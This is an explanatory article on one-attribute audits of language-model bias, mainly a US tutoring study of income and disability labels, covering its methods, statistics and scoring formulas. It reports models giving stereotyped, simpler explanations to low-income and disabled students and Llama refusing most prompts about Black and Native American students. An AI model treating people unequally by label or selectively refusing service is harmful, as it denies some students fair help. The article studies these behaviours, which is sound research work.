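# One-attribute audits of language model bias in US settings: findings on income and disability, reverse bias, and what the audits miss

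## What is a one-attribute audit of a language model?

An audit of a language model tests for unequal treatment. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. The auditor gives the model prompts that differ only in their description of a person, called the profile, and compares the outputs. An attribute is a way in which people differ, such as income, and a label is one value of it, such as "low-income". In a one-attribute audit, each prompt contains one demographic label and no other details about the person.

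The method predates language models. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to labour economists who answered real job postings with fictitious applications, identical except for a distinctively White- or Black-sounding name, and compared how often employers called back. In the best-known of these experiments (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more interview invitations than those with Black-sounding names (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024, *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*).

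Computer scientists studying bias began mostly with gender, treated as male or female, and less often with race. Income and disability came later and still get less attention. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the literature up to the end of 2023 and found 114 papers on gender bias and 36 on race, but only 11 on bias against disabled people and 4 on socioeconomic status. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, lists eight published benchmarks (standard test sets) for gender and seven for race, but only two for socioeconomic status and two for health, a category that includes physical disability.

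### One comparison, step by step

*LLMs are Biased Teachers*, a tutoring audit by Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), illustrates the procedure. The auditor picks a topic, such as exchange rates, and writes two prompts. One begins "You are teaching a low-income student", and the other begins "You are teaching a high-income student". Both then ask for an explanation that suits the student's experience and prior knowledge. Apart from the income label, neither prompt contains any information about the student, such as a test score or school record.

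The model writes an explanation for each student. When Weissburg and colleagues tried this topic on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the explanation for the low-income student told a story about friends who trade apples for oranges, while the one for the high-income student referred to international business and investments.

Such contrasts are hard to add up, so the auditor turns each text into a number. Weissburg and colleagues use three readability formulas, which use surface features such as sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade at which a reader could follow the text. They average the three results to get the text's grade level, where about 8 means middle-school prose and about 13 means college prose. If, for example, the low-income explanation scores 9.1 and the high-income one scores 10.3, the gap on this topic is −1.2 grades.

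One gap proves little. The next topic might give +0.5, and even the same prompt need not give the same output twice. Auditors usually set the model's "temperature", which governs how much randomness enters its choice of words, to zero, but this does not remove all variation. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, therefore includes a control in which 500 identical cases went through the same model twice, to measure how often its answer flips for no reason at all. The remedy is to repeat the comparison over many topics, 207 of them in the tutoring audit, and take the mean difference:

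D = (1/T) × Σ [g(low-income, t) − g(high-income, t)]

Here g is the grade level of the explanation, t is a topic and T is the number of topics. If D is near zero, the label makes no difference on average. If D is well below zero, the model writes simpler explanations for students the prompt calls low-income.

This is the generation task, in which the model writes its own text. In a ranking task, the model instead picks one of several ready-made explanations of different difficulty, presented in shuffled order. The level of the explanation it picks replaces the grade level, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

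### Invented people and stated labels

A common definition, which Gupta, Venkit and colleagues quote, counts a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different social group. Nobody can test this on a real student. Real low-income and high-income students also differ in their schools, their earlier results and much else, any of which could explain a difference in how a model tutors them. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) therefore uses paired prompts about invented students in which only identity varies, so that the auditor can trace a difference in output to identity more directly. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) also had an ethical reason for choosing synthetic profiles in *Compounding Disadvantage*, an audit of explanations for Indian and American students. They wanted to avoid exposing members of marginalised groups to harm.

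The tutoring prompts state the label, whereas the résumé experiments hinted at it through a name. This choice affects how often a model recognises the user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models and signalled the user's race and gender through an explicit statement, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. They then asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation.

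An explicit label ensures that the model picks up the attribute and adds little other information, whereas a name also hints at social class and dialect changes the wording of the request. The case for explicit labels is even stronger for income and disability, because a first name is an unclear signal of income and hardly signals disability.

Stating the attribute outright makes an audit less realistic, since few students introduce themselves to a tutor as low-income. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that models can infer such facts from names, essays and postcodes. That only partly answers the objection, because a result obtained with one cue may not hold for another. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Tonneau and colleagues examined, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions. The same was true for gender. They did not test income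 or disability, so the size of the problem there is unknown, but it seems safest to read an explicit-label audit as measuring how a model responds to a stated label, not how it treats the people the label describes.

A stated label also makes the purpose of the test fairly obvious. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of prompts that openly asked it to allocate authority or resources between groups, but only 1.6% of sentence completions about the same groups. When it did answer, it made the stereotyped choice every time on the allocation prompts and 57% of the time on the completions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tried to avoid this problem in some of the tests in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* by varying the quality of the applications along with the names, so that no single prompt looked like an audit.

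### Why change one label at a time?

Researchers audit one attribute at a time mainly because it requires fewer profiles. The American half of the audit by Gupta and colleagues uses seven attributes with 25 labels in total. Testing each label on its own would take 25 profiles. Testing every combination of one label from each attribute would take 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 4,860 profiles, of which Gupta and colleagues tested 100.

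With a fixed number of explanations, testing more labels or combinations leaves fewer for each. At 21 maths problems each, those 100 profiles produced 2,100 explanations per model. Spread evenly, that total would give 84 explanations for each of 25 single labels, but fewer than one for each of the 4,860 combinations. An auditor who combines labels can still get large samples by pooling the results by label, but each average then depends somewhat on which other labels the sample contains.

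A one-attribute audit also makes the cause of a difference clear. If only the income label changes and a gap persists across about two hundred topics, the income label caused it. If a profile describes someone as low-income, rural and disabled, the auditor has to work out which of the three caused the gap, or whether the combination did.

An attribute left out of a prompt may still have a default value in the model. When Tonneau and colleagues asked three models for the user's race without giving any cue, two answered "White" for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered "unknown". For some models, a prompt about "a low-income student" may therefore be equivalent to a prompt about a low-income White student.

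### How to read the numbers

An audit produces a long list of mean differences. For each one, the reader needs to know how big it is and whether chance could have produced it.

Take a case from Gupta and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, explained problems from an engineering entrance exam to invented American students. The explanations averaged grade 11.33 for able-bodied profiles and 10.57 for disabled ones, a mean difference of 0.76 grades. (The profiles carried other labels as well, and each average runs over all of them.) Whether 0.76 is a lot depends on how much the explanations vary in any case. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, takes this into account:

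d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores typically scatter around their mean, and a "pooled" one combines the scatter within the two groups. Gupta and colleagues report d = 0.38, which implies a standard deviation of 0.76 / 0.38 = 2.0 grades. The disability label therefore shifts the average by a little over a third of a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen explanation for an able-bodied student will be more complex than one for a disabled student about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

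Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these values are arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same field. Lakens also points out that several different quantities are called Cohen's d, so two audits can find the same gap but report quite different values. Audit data come in pairs, with the same topic explained once for each label. An analyst may divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the scores, as above, or by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, which is often smaller. If the two scores on a topic correlate at 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.26 grades instead of 2.0, and the same gap of 0.76 grades gives a d of 0.60.

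Statistical significance is different from the size of a gap. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the label had no effect, and results with p below 0.05 are conventionally called significant. The p-value depends heavily on the amount of data, so a trivial gap can be significant in a large audit, and a small audit can miss a serious one. For example, with 25 independent explanations per group, a d of 0.38 gives a test statistic of about 1.3, below the roughly 2 needed for significance. With 200 per group, the same d gives 3.8.

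Audits also run many tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. An attribute with five labels gives ten pairs to compare, and an audit may cover several attributes, models and tasks. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018) calculate in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* that if 20 independent comparisons involve no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

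The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result needs p below 0.0025. This guards well against false alarms but also discards real effects. Many auditors instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its place in the order. Jafari and Ansari-Pour apply it to ten p-values, of which the smallest four are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03. All four pass the 5% threshold before correction. Bonferroni's method keeps two of them, while the false discovery rate method keeps three, because 0.006 × 10/3 = 0.02 is below 0.05 but 0.03 × 10/4 = 0.075 is not.

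Correcting for multiple comparisons can leave an audit with no significant results. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. About two of these would be expected to reach significance at the 5% level by chance alone. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 remained significant after correction, and whether the model rated or ranked the applications mattered about as much as the name on them.

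### Stereotype bias and reverse bias

A gap in treatment that agrees with a common social stereotype is stereotype bias, and one that contradicts a stereotype is reverse bias. Weissburg and colleagues found both in one ranking task, in which GPT-4o matched news articles at three levels of difficulty to students. The model chose easier articles for "female" students than for "male" ones, which fits an old stereotype about intellectual ability. It also chose harder articles for "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent" students than for "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" ones, although the stereotype of disabled people would predict the opposite.

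Reverse bias also counts as bias. Weissburg and colleagues use "bias" in its statistical sense, to mean any unequal treatment of groups, and they count both directions as harmful because students learn best from material that is neither too hard nor too easy for them. Not all authors use "reverse bias" in the same way. Gupta and colleagues report that disabled profiles receive simpler explanations under the heading "Disability Reverse Bias", but this is stereotype bias by the definition used here.

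Weissburg and colleagues found their largest bias scores for income and disability, attributes that earlier research had mostly overlooked. It is unclear how far other audits support this finding, or why some of the disability results go in the opposite direction from the one expected. The design is also disputed. Gupta and colleagues argue that testing one label at a time hides disadvantages that appear only when labels combine, but a large gap between two combined profiles might be just the sum of several single-label effects.

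## What did the main US-centred audit find for income and disability?

The tutoring audit by Weissburg and colleagues found its highest bias scores for income and disability and its lowest for sex/gender and race/ethnicity. The direction of the bias depended on the task. The three models that went through the most tests generally picked harder ready-made texts for disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but when they wrote their own explanations, they wrote simpler ones for disabled students.

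The audit grew out of research on "personas", in which researchers told a language model to play a person with certain characteristics. They found that the model took on stereotypes about that person and sometimes reasoned worse as a result. Weissburg and colleagues instead had the model play a teacher and gave the characteristics to the student. They posted the paper in October 2024 and published it in April 2025 in the *Findings* of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

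### Labels and models

The audit uses 27 demographic labels in six groups: race/ethnicity, sex/gender, disability status, religion, national origin and income. The disability labels include "physically disabled", "able-bodied", "neurotypical" and "neurodivergent" (a term for people with conditions such as autism or dyslexia). Three further labels, "beginner", "average" and "expert", describe ability directly. They serve as a reference because a model that does the task correctly should give beginners the easiest texts and experts the hardest.

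Weissburg and colleagues also tested other wordings. "Man" and "woman" produced similar patterns to "male" and "female" but smaller gaps. They kept "male" and "female" because these fit US education data better. Replacing "student" with "person" or "individual" made no significant difference.

The audit covered nine models, but because of limited time and money, not every test was run on every model. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did the ranking task on all five sets of texts and the generation task on all 207 topics. Four others (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did the ranking task on two or three sets. The remaining two, o1-preview and Mistral Large 2, did no ranking and generated explanations for only 26 topics. The main findings therefore rest on three models, with the other six as a partial check.

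### The texts

For the ranking task, Weissburg and colleagues assembled five datasets, each with the same subjects explained at several levels of difficulty.

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Subjects | Levels | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News In Levels | News site for learners of English | 3,555 | 3 | 10,665 |
| Generated (diverse) | GPT-4o | 524 | 5 | 2,620 |
| MATH-50 | Competition problems with solutions | 7 | 5 | 1,750 |
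| WIRED | Transcripts of a video series, which GPT-4o turned into prose | 26 | 5 | 1,350 |
| Generated (WIRED) | GPT-4o, on the same subjects as the videos | 26 | 5 | 1,350 |

The total is 17,735, which the paper describes as "over 17,000 educational explanations". The models chose from these texts rather than writing them. The total also seems to count some texts more than once. The 26 WIRED subjects at five levels make only 130 texts, but Weissburg and colleagues showed each subject to the models in ten different orders to get a larger sample. There are probably closer to 15,300 distinct texts, about 70% of which are news articles.

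"Difficulty" means something different in each dataset. Each news article has three versions that tell much the same story in increasingly hard English. In one about a meteor shower, the easiest version has sentences of about six words, and the hardest mentions "time-lapse footage" and particles that enter the atmosphere "on parallel courses". In the WIRED set, the content also changes. The easiest text on origami describes how to fold a paper crane, while the harder ones discuss solar panels that unfold in space. In MATH-50, the problems get harder without necessarily using harder language. An easy algebra problem is to find the positive whole number n that minimises n/2 + 18/n, and a hard one is to find the remainder when one polynomial is divided by another.

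The 207 topics of the generation task are ones that often attract stereotypes, and they include the 26 WIRED subjects.

### The prompts

The standing instructions cast the model as a helpful teacher, "responsible for personalizing the learning experience for your students". In the ranking task, the model had to choose an explanation "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic". The message that followed began "Today you are teaching", described the student with a single label, such as "a low-income student", and ended "Do not provide reasoning, only the letter of the choice." In the generation task, the model had to write "the most suitable explanation".

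This wording requires the model to estimate the student's abilities but gives it only the label to go on. A model could still choose the same level for everyone, which would count as unbiased, but the instruction encourages it to use the label. The audit therefore measures what a model guesses about a student when it has to guess. A real tutoring product might well include a similar instruction to personalise, but it would usually have other information about the student.

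In a variant of the ranking task, the model played the student and chose an explanation for itself. Weissburg and colleagues set the temperature to zero throughout and switched off safety filters where they could. They let the models reply in free text because strict output formats can affect reasoning.

### When the models chose a text

GPT-4o showed reverse bias for disability, choosing harder texts for disabled and neurodivergent students. Its results for race/ethnicity, sex/gender and religion were mixed. For example, "male" scored above "female" but was not the highest-scoring label in its group. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed reverse bias in all six groups, with some variation between datasets. For income, this means both models tended to give harder texts to low-income students than to high-income students.

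Many of the models gave the "expert" and "high-income" labels easier texts than they should have received. When Weissburg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify these choices, it replied that advanced students are best suited to "high-level" explanations. It did not describe any other low-scoring label as advanced, so the researchers treat "expert" and "high-income" as special cases. The low scores for "high-income" therefore don't show that the models think highly of low-income students.

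GPT-4o may have interpreted "high-level" as a short overview without detail, which can be the easiest text on the list. This is a guess, and a model's account of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused it. But if a model can give an expert a text that is too easy, the level it picks is an imperfect measure of its estimate of the student's ability. The problem is worst for income, because the income labels followed the same pattern as the reference labels in nearly every experiment. That similarity suggests that the models treat a student's income much as they treat a direct statement of ability.

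To compare attributes, Weissburg and colleagues use two scores. Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) measures how far a group's labels typically lie from their average, and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the gap between the highest and lowest label. Averaged over the tests, income had the highest MAB, while income and disability had the highest MDB. In the October 2024 version of the paper, they also describe religion as very high on MDB. Neither score shows the direction of bias, so an unexpectedly low result for "high-income" raises the income score just as an unexpectedly high one would. No model was clearly the most biased, and the news dataset consistently gave the highest scores.

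The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Weissburg and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks the labels on each subject and checks whether some consistently rank higher than others. The p-value was below 0.001 for every group, apart from occasional exceptions for national origin. However, the news dataset alone has 3,555 choices per label, and with that much data even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. The test also covers each group as a whole, so a significant result for disability does not show which disability labels differ.

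Weissburg and colleagues attribute the exceptions for national origin to the group's lack of a privileged label, such as "citizen". They add that the group's average was often the lowest of all six, meaning that models often gave easier texts to students of any listed national origin than to students in the other groups. Comparing labels within the group cannot show this.

### Llama's refusals

Sometimes a model objected that choosing a text based on the label would be wrong, but chose one anyway. These partial refusals had little effect on the results. Llama 3.1 405B also refused outright to answer more than 90% of the prompts about "black" and "native american" students, but fewer than 20% of those about any other label.

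Weissburg and colleagues removed the full refusals from the data, which widened the error bars and may have left an unrepresentative set of answers. If Llama refuses 90% of the prompts about Black students on 3,555 news articles, only about 355 choices are left, and the articles with answers may differ from the rest. The bias score also ignores the refusals themselves, even though a tutor that gives most Black students no text is treating them very differently. The low scores for race/ethnicity are therefore not evidence that Llama treats races alike.

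### When the models wrote the text

In the generation task, Weissburg and colleagues also tested five reference labels, the audiences from the WIRED videos. The grade level of the models' writing rose in the expected order, from about 7 for a child to 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student, 17 for a graduate student and 20 for an expert. This shows that the models can adjust their writing to a reader and that grade level captures the adjustment.

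These are the three readability formulas behind the grade level:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Gunning Fog = 0.4 × [(words per sentence) + (percentage of words with three or more syllables)]

Coleman–Liau = 0.0588 × (characters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8

All three formulas depend only on the length of words and sentences. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 5.85 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 8.0. If the writer joins sentences so that they average 20 words, the grade rises to 9.9, although the content has not changed. A lower grade for disabled students therefore means shorter words or sentences. The ideas may also be simpler, but the formulas do not measure that.

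On this measure, all three main models showed strong stereotype bias for disability, income and national origin. They wrote simpler text for disabled students than for able-bodied ones, and for low-income students than for high-income ones. Results for the other three groups were less consistent. The table compares the two tasks, with a dash where Weissburg and colleagues state no overall direction of bias for a group.

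| Attribute | Ranking: GPT-4o | Ranking: Gemini and Llama | Generation: GPT-4o | Generation: Gemini | Generation: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | reverse | reverse | stereotype | stereotype | stereotype |
| Income | – | reverse | stereotype | stereotype | stereotype |
| National origin | – | reverse | stereotype | stereotype | stereotype |
| Race/ethnicity | mixed | reverse | mixed | stereotype | mixed |
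| Sex/gender | mixed | reverse | mixed | reverse | reverse |
| Religion | mixed | reverse | mixed | mixed | stereotype |

The disability row is the most striking because all three models changed direction between the ranking and generation tasks. An auditor who ran only the ranking task would have reported that models overestimate disabled students or compensate in their favour, the opposite of what the generation task alone would have suggested. For income, the generation result is easier to interpret than the ranking result because the reference labels followed the expected pattern in the generation task.

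Some of the bias was in the content of the explanations, which readability formulas don't measure. In the exchange-rate example, which used apples for one student and investments for the other, GPT-4o used longer words for the high-income student and also assumed that the student or their family already dealt with investments. When explaining border security, it assumed that a Hispanic student might have personal connections to the topic, but it didn't assume this for students of any other race or ethnicity. It described plumbing to a Christian student as a way of looking after resources that God has provided.

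Weissburg and colleagues selected these passages as illustrations, so the passages can't be used to estimate how common such content is. They do report that all the models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English and every other student got answers in English. The readability formulas are designed for English, so any Spanish replies included in the averages would make the Hispanic scores hard to compare with the rest.

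### Topic, mathematics and role

Weissburg and colleagues did not find that bias in the news dataset varied by topic, which they tested because stereotypes often concern particular subjects. They sorted the articles by hand into seven topics and compared the models' choices in each. Most of the variation between topics was within the error bars, and the trends matched those for the whole dataset. They then used a program to sort the articles into between 4 and 70 topics. With more topics, the results varied more, but the margins of error also grew.

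This null result is fairly convincing for broad topics, where seven groups would have about 500 articles each. It is weaker for narrow topics, where 70 groups would have only about 50 each, so a moderate effect could go undetected. The result also applies only to the choice of news articles. The border-security example suggests that topic may matter more for what a model writes.

Given maths problems and solutions from MATH-50, GPT-4o showed patterns similar to those in the news dataset for most groups. These again included reverse bias for disability, with GPT-4o giving disabled students harder problems as well as harder prose. Weissburg and colleagues found the similarity surprising, because the difficulty of a maths problem has little to do with the complexity of its language. The finding rules out one simple explanation of the ranking results, that GPT-4o matches students only to a style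 of English.

Weissburg and colleagues also compared the teacher and student roles in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o showed similar trends in both roles for all the groups. The researchers conclude that it relies on the label in either role and does not distinguish between teaching a disabled student and being one. The other two models were less consistent, and their results varied for income, religion and national origin.

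### Limits of the audit

Weissburg and colleagues state several limits. They tested general-purpose models, not products built for teaching. Their prompts stated the label outright and gave no other information about the student, so the test resembles a first meeting. A real tutoring program would gradually collect evidence of the student's performance, which might correct the initial bias, although a bad start could still delay useful help for some groups. They leave to later research how the bias develops over time and how it affects learning.

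Weissburg and colleagues count both directions of bias as harmful, but no student read any of the texts. The audit can show that a model gave two students different levels, but not which student got the wrong one. This gap matters for disability, where the labels are also very broad. Simpler wording might help some neurodivergent students but would be pointless or insulting for many physically disabled ones, and a single label in a prompt doesn't specify what a particular student needs.

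The study is "US-based" in a limited sense. Its authors work at US universities, drew on US education data to choose labels, and measured complexity by US school grade. The prompts and texts are in English, but the largest dataset comes from a website for people learning English, and the study involved no American students, teachers or classrooms. Weissburg and colleagues warn that the texts reflect English-speaking cultures and that other languages and school systems would need new methods. They took their idea of a "common" stereotype from an existing dataset and acknowledge that stereotypes differ between cultures.

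The audit tested models from 2024, and those with dates in the paper run from January to September of that year. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and considered it a legacy system by late 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Gupta and colleagues later repeated the one-label design and reported matching bias scores, but two of their four models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Developers have since changed the models and their training, so the gaps may differ in size or direction in current systems.

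## What do the audit's bias scores measure?

The claim that income and disability attract the most bias rests on two scores, Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB). Weissburg and colleagues average the model's treatment of each label over all topics, standardise these averages within each attribute, and calculate both scores from the results. As printed, the standardising formula removes the size of the gaps between labels, so the scores can't show whether income made more difference than race. But the published results suggest that the actual calculation may have been different.

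### The average for each label

In the ranking task, the average is the mean choice value (MCV):

MCV(label) = (1/T) × Σ level(label, t)

Here level(label, t) is the difficulty of the text the model picked for a student with that label on topic t, and T is the number of topics. If a model gives low-income students the easiest version (level 1) of 20 news articles, the middle version (level 2) of 50 and the hardest version (level 3) of 30, their MCV is (20 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 30 × 3) / 100 = 2.1.

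This average treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which may not be true. It also hides erratic choices, because a model that always picks level 2 has the same MCV as one that picks level 1 half the time and level 3 the other half.

In the generation task, the average is the mean grade level (MGL):

MGL(label) = (1/T) × Σ g(label, t)

Here g is again the grade level of the model's explanation. Weissburg and colleagues average three readability formulas because researchers have not agreed on which is best. The choice of formula makes little difference, since the three grades correlate above 0.96 on the study's texts.

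The text in the earlier Flesch–Kincaid example scored 8.0 with 15 words per sentence. If it averages 4.7 characters per word and 10% of its words have three or more syllables, it scores 10.0 on Gunning Fog and 9.9 on Coleman–Liau. Its grade level, the average of the three scores, is then 9.3. Adding 2.5 words to the average sentence raises the grade level by about 0.75, almost as much as the gap between able-bodied and disabled profiles in the GPT-4o-mini example.

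### From averages to bias scores

A difference of 0.3 means one thing on a three-level scale, another on a five-level scale and another again in school grades. To compare tests, Weissburg and colleagues convert each label's average into a standardised score:

z(label) = (average for the label − mean for the attribute) / standard deviation for the attribute

The mean and standard deviation are those of the averages of all the labels in the attribute. With k labels, the two bias scores are:

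MAB = (1/k) × Σ |z(label)|

MDB = highest z − lowest z

The standard deviation grows in proportion to the gaps, so dividing by it cancels their size. The table applies the formulas to invented averages.

| Label averages (grades) | Largest gap | Standard deviation | Standardised scores | MAB | MDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| 8, 10, 12 | 4 | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
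| 9.9, 10.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8, 12 | 4 | 2 | −1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9, 9, 11, 11 | 2 | 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9, 10, 10, 11 | 2 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.83 |

The scores describe the shape of the spread in grades, not its size. A gap of 0.2 grades gets the same scores as a gap of four grades, and an attribute with two labels always scores 1 and 2, whatever the model does. The last two rows have the same largest gap but different scores, because the labels form two clusters in one row and spread out around the middle in the other.

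They also depend on the number of labels. With three labels, MAB must lie between 0.82 and 0.94 and MDB between 2.12 and 2.45. With five, the ranges are 0.63 to 0.98 and 2.04 to 3.16. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by k. Dividing by k − 1 changes the numbers but leaves the problem.)

A perfectly even-handed model gets no score, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A model whose averages differ only by random noise gets scores in the same range as a heavily biased one. A lower score therefore need not mean smaller gaps, although Weissburg and colleagues describe lower scores as better.

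### Does income really show the highest bias?

If Weissburg and colleagues followed the printed formula, the high scores for income would show only that the averages for the income labels formed a certain pattern. The gap between low-income and high-income students could still be smaller than the gap between Black and White students. Similarly, the high scores for the news articles would not show that the gaps were widest in that dataset. Their abstract also reports similar bias in all frontier models (the most capable at the time). The formula would largely guarantee this result because it confines every model's scores to the same narrow range.

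But the printed formula fits the published results poorly. Weissburg and colleagues discuss two income labels, "low-income" and "high-income". If these were the only two, income's MDB would always be 2, the lowest possible value, so income could not have had the highest MDB. With a third label, its MDB could reach at most 2.45, which attributes with more labels can easily exceed. MAB and MDB also tend to move in opposite directions. For a fixed number of labels, MAB is highest when the averages form two equal clusters, while MDB is highest when one label sits at each extreme and the rest are in the middle, so it would be a little odd for income to have the highest score on both.

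Weissburg and colleagues may have divided by the standard deviation of the individual choices or texts. The scores would then resemble Cohen's d, and comparing them across attributes would make sense. For example, if individual texts had a standard deviation of 2 grades, averages of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 would give an MDB of 0.1, while averages of 8, 10 and 12 would give an MDB of 2.

Weissburg and colleagues refer readers to their appendix for the mean and standard deviation of each group. Multiplying an attribute's MDB by the standard deviation used to calculate it gives the gap in levels or grades for that test. This doesn't work for the headline comparison, which averages scores over several tests with different standard deviations. The release statement lists datasets but no code, so it doesn't show how they did the calculation.

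The later audit by Gupta and colleagues reprints the formulas for MAB and MDB, but its results don't match them. It reports MDB values for income of 0.61 and 0.81 "grade levels", although the printed MDB has no units and can't be below 2. Disability has two labels in this audit, so its MAB should be 1 in every test, but the results include 0.04 and 3.54. The appendix also expands the abbreviations differently, as "Maximum Absolute Bias" and "Maximum Deviation from Baseline".

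Gupta and colleagues say that their one-label scores match those of the original audit, but the match is hard to interpret. If both teams used the printed formula, their scores would probably be close even if the underlying gaps were very different. If either team used a different formula, the scores may not measure the same thing.

The original audit's other main results do not have this problem. Standardising doesn't change the order of the labels, so it does not affect whether a model wrote simpler text for disabled students than for able-bodied ones. The Friedman test doesn't use the bias scores. So there is good evidence that income and disability labels changed what the models did. Showing that they mattered more than race or gender would require the raw gaps, or effect sizes that divide those gaps by the variation between individual texts.

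### Is a simpler explanation worse?

Even the raw gaps would not show which student got the worse explanation. Weissburg and colleagues count bias in either direction as harmful because students learn best from texts at the right level. They also cite research finding that human teachers' biased assumptions damage students' performance. The ranking task resembles what a tutoring program does when it picks from existing lessons, so a wrong guess about a student's ability could lead to the wrong lesson.

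This argument shows that a poor match is harmful. Showing that a difference is harmful takes an extra assumption, that the two students need the same level of explanation. If the model then gives one of them grade 9 and the other grade 11, the two errors add up to at least two grades, whatever the right level is. The difference is therefore a minimum for the total error, although it doesn't show which student's error is larger.

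For income, the assumption is reasonable for an individual student, because family income is a poor predictor of what a student knows about exchange rates. It is less reasonable for averages, since low-income students may have had fewer opportunities to learn a subject. A tutor could find out what a student knows by asking a question or two, but the models in the audit could not.

The average over labels can also be a poor benchmark, because a model can misjudge everyone. Weissburg and colleagues measure bias as distance from this average, assuming that these tools will serve majority students best. When Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose competition maths problems for invented American students, the problems it picked had an average difficulty level of 1.71 out of 5. Two-thirds of the profiles described students at Ivy League universities, so many of the problems were probably too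 easy. In such a case, the students with the highest scores may be the best served, even if they are far from the average.

Disability is harder to judge, because a simpler explanation might be a good accommodation. Shorter sentences can make a text easier to read without removing any ideas, which might help a student with dyslexia. The readability formulas come from attempts to make writing clearer, and a low grade is usually desirable in a manual. Gunning published the Fog index in a 1952 book called *The Technique of Clear Writing*, and Kincaid and colleagues derived their grade-level formula in 1975 for enlisted personnel in the US Navy.

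Weissburg and colleagues accept that the line between stereotyping and accommodation is unclear. They note that students, especially those from marginalised groups, tend to do better with teachers they can relate to, and call for more research on what separates a relatable AI teacher from a stereotyping one. Gupta and colleagues say they do not treat simplicity as inherently inferior or any level of complexity as ideal. But they write in their abstract that marginalised profiles receive "lower-quality outputs", which a measure of complexity alone cannot show.

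The accommodation argument works best when the model changes the wording but keeps the content, and when the student needs the change, which many physically disabled students do not. It doesn't cover responses that leave out content, such as an explanation of exchange rates that only describes swapping fruit. Grade level doesn't distinguish these cases, so the generation results for disability are evidence of different treatment but only weak evidence of worse teaching.

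### Readability and mathematics

Readability formulas are least informative in mathematics, where a short sentence can be very hard to follow. In MATH-50, the set of competition problems, the solution to one of the easiest problems begins "By AM-GM", referring to the theorem that the average of positive numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean. A student who has never met the theorem would not understand the step, but the formulas count only a few short words. The sample solution at the highest level also uses plain phrases such as "We have that" and "Note that", but the algebra between them is difficult.

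Weissburg and colleagues used these problems only in the ranking task, where the published difficulty level replaces readability. Gupta and colleagues also applied the readability formulas to explanations that models wrote for maths problems. For GPT-4o-mini and American profiles, the grade levels of individual explanations ranged from 1.1 to 31.8, although the original audit defines its scale as running from 0 to 25. These extremes probably occur because equations and numbered steps lack normal words and sentence endings, so a program may count a whole derivation as one long sentence. Averages over many explanations are steadier, but a difference between averages could still partly reflect layout.

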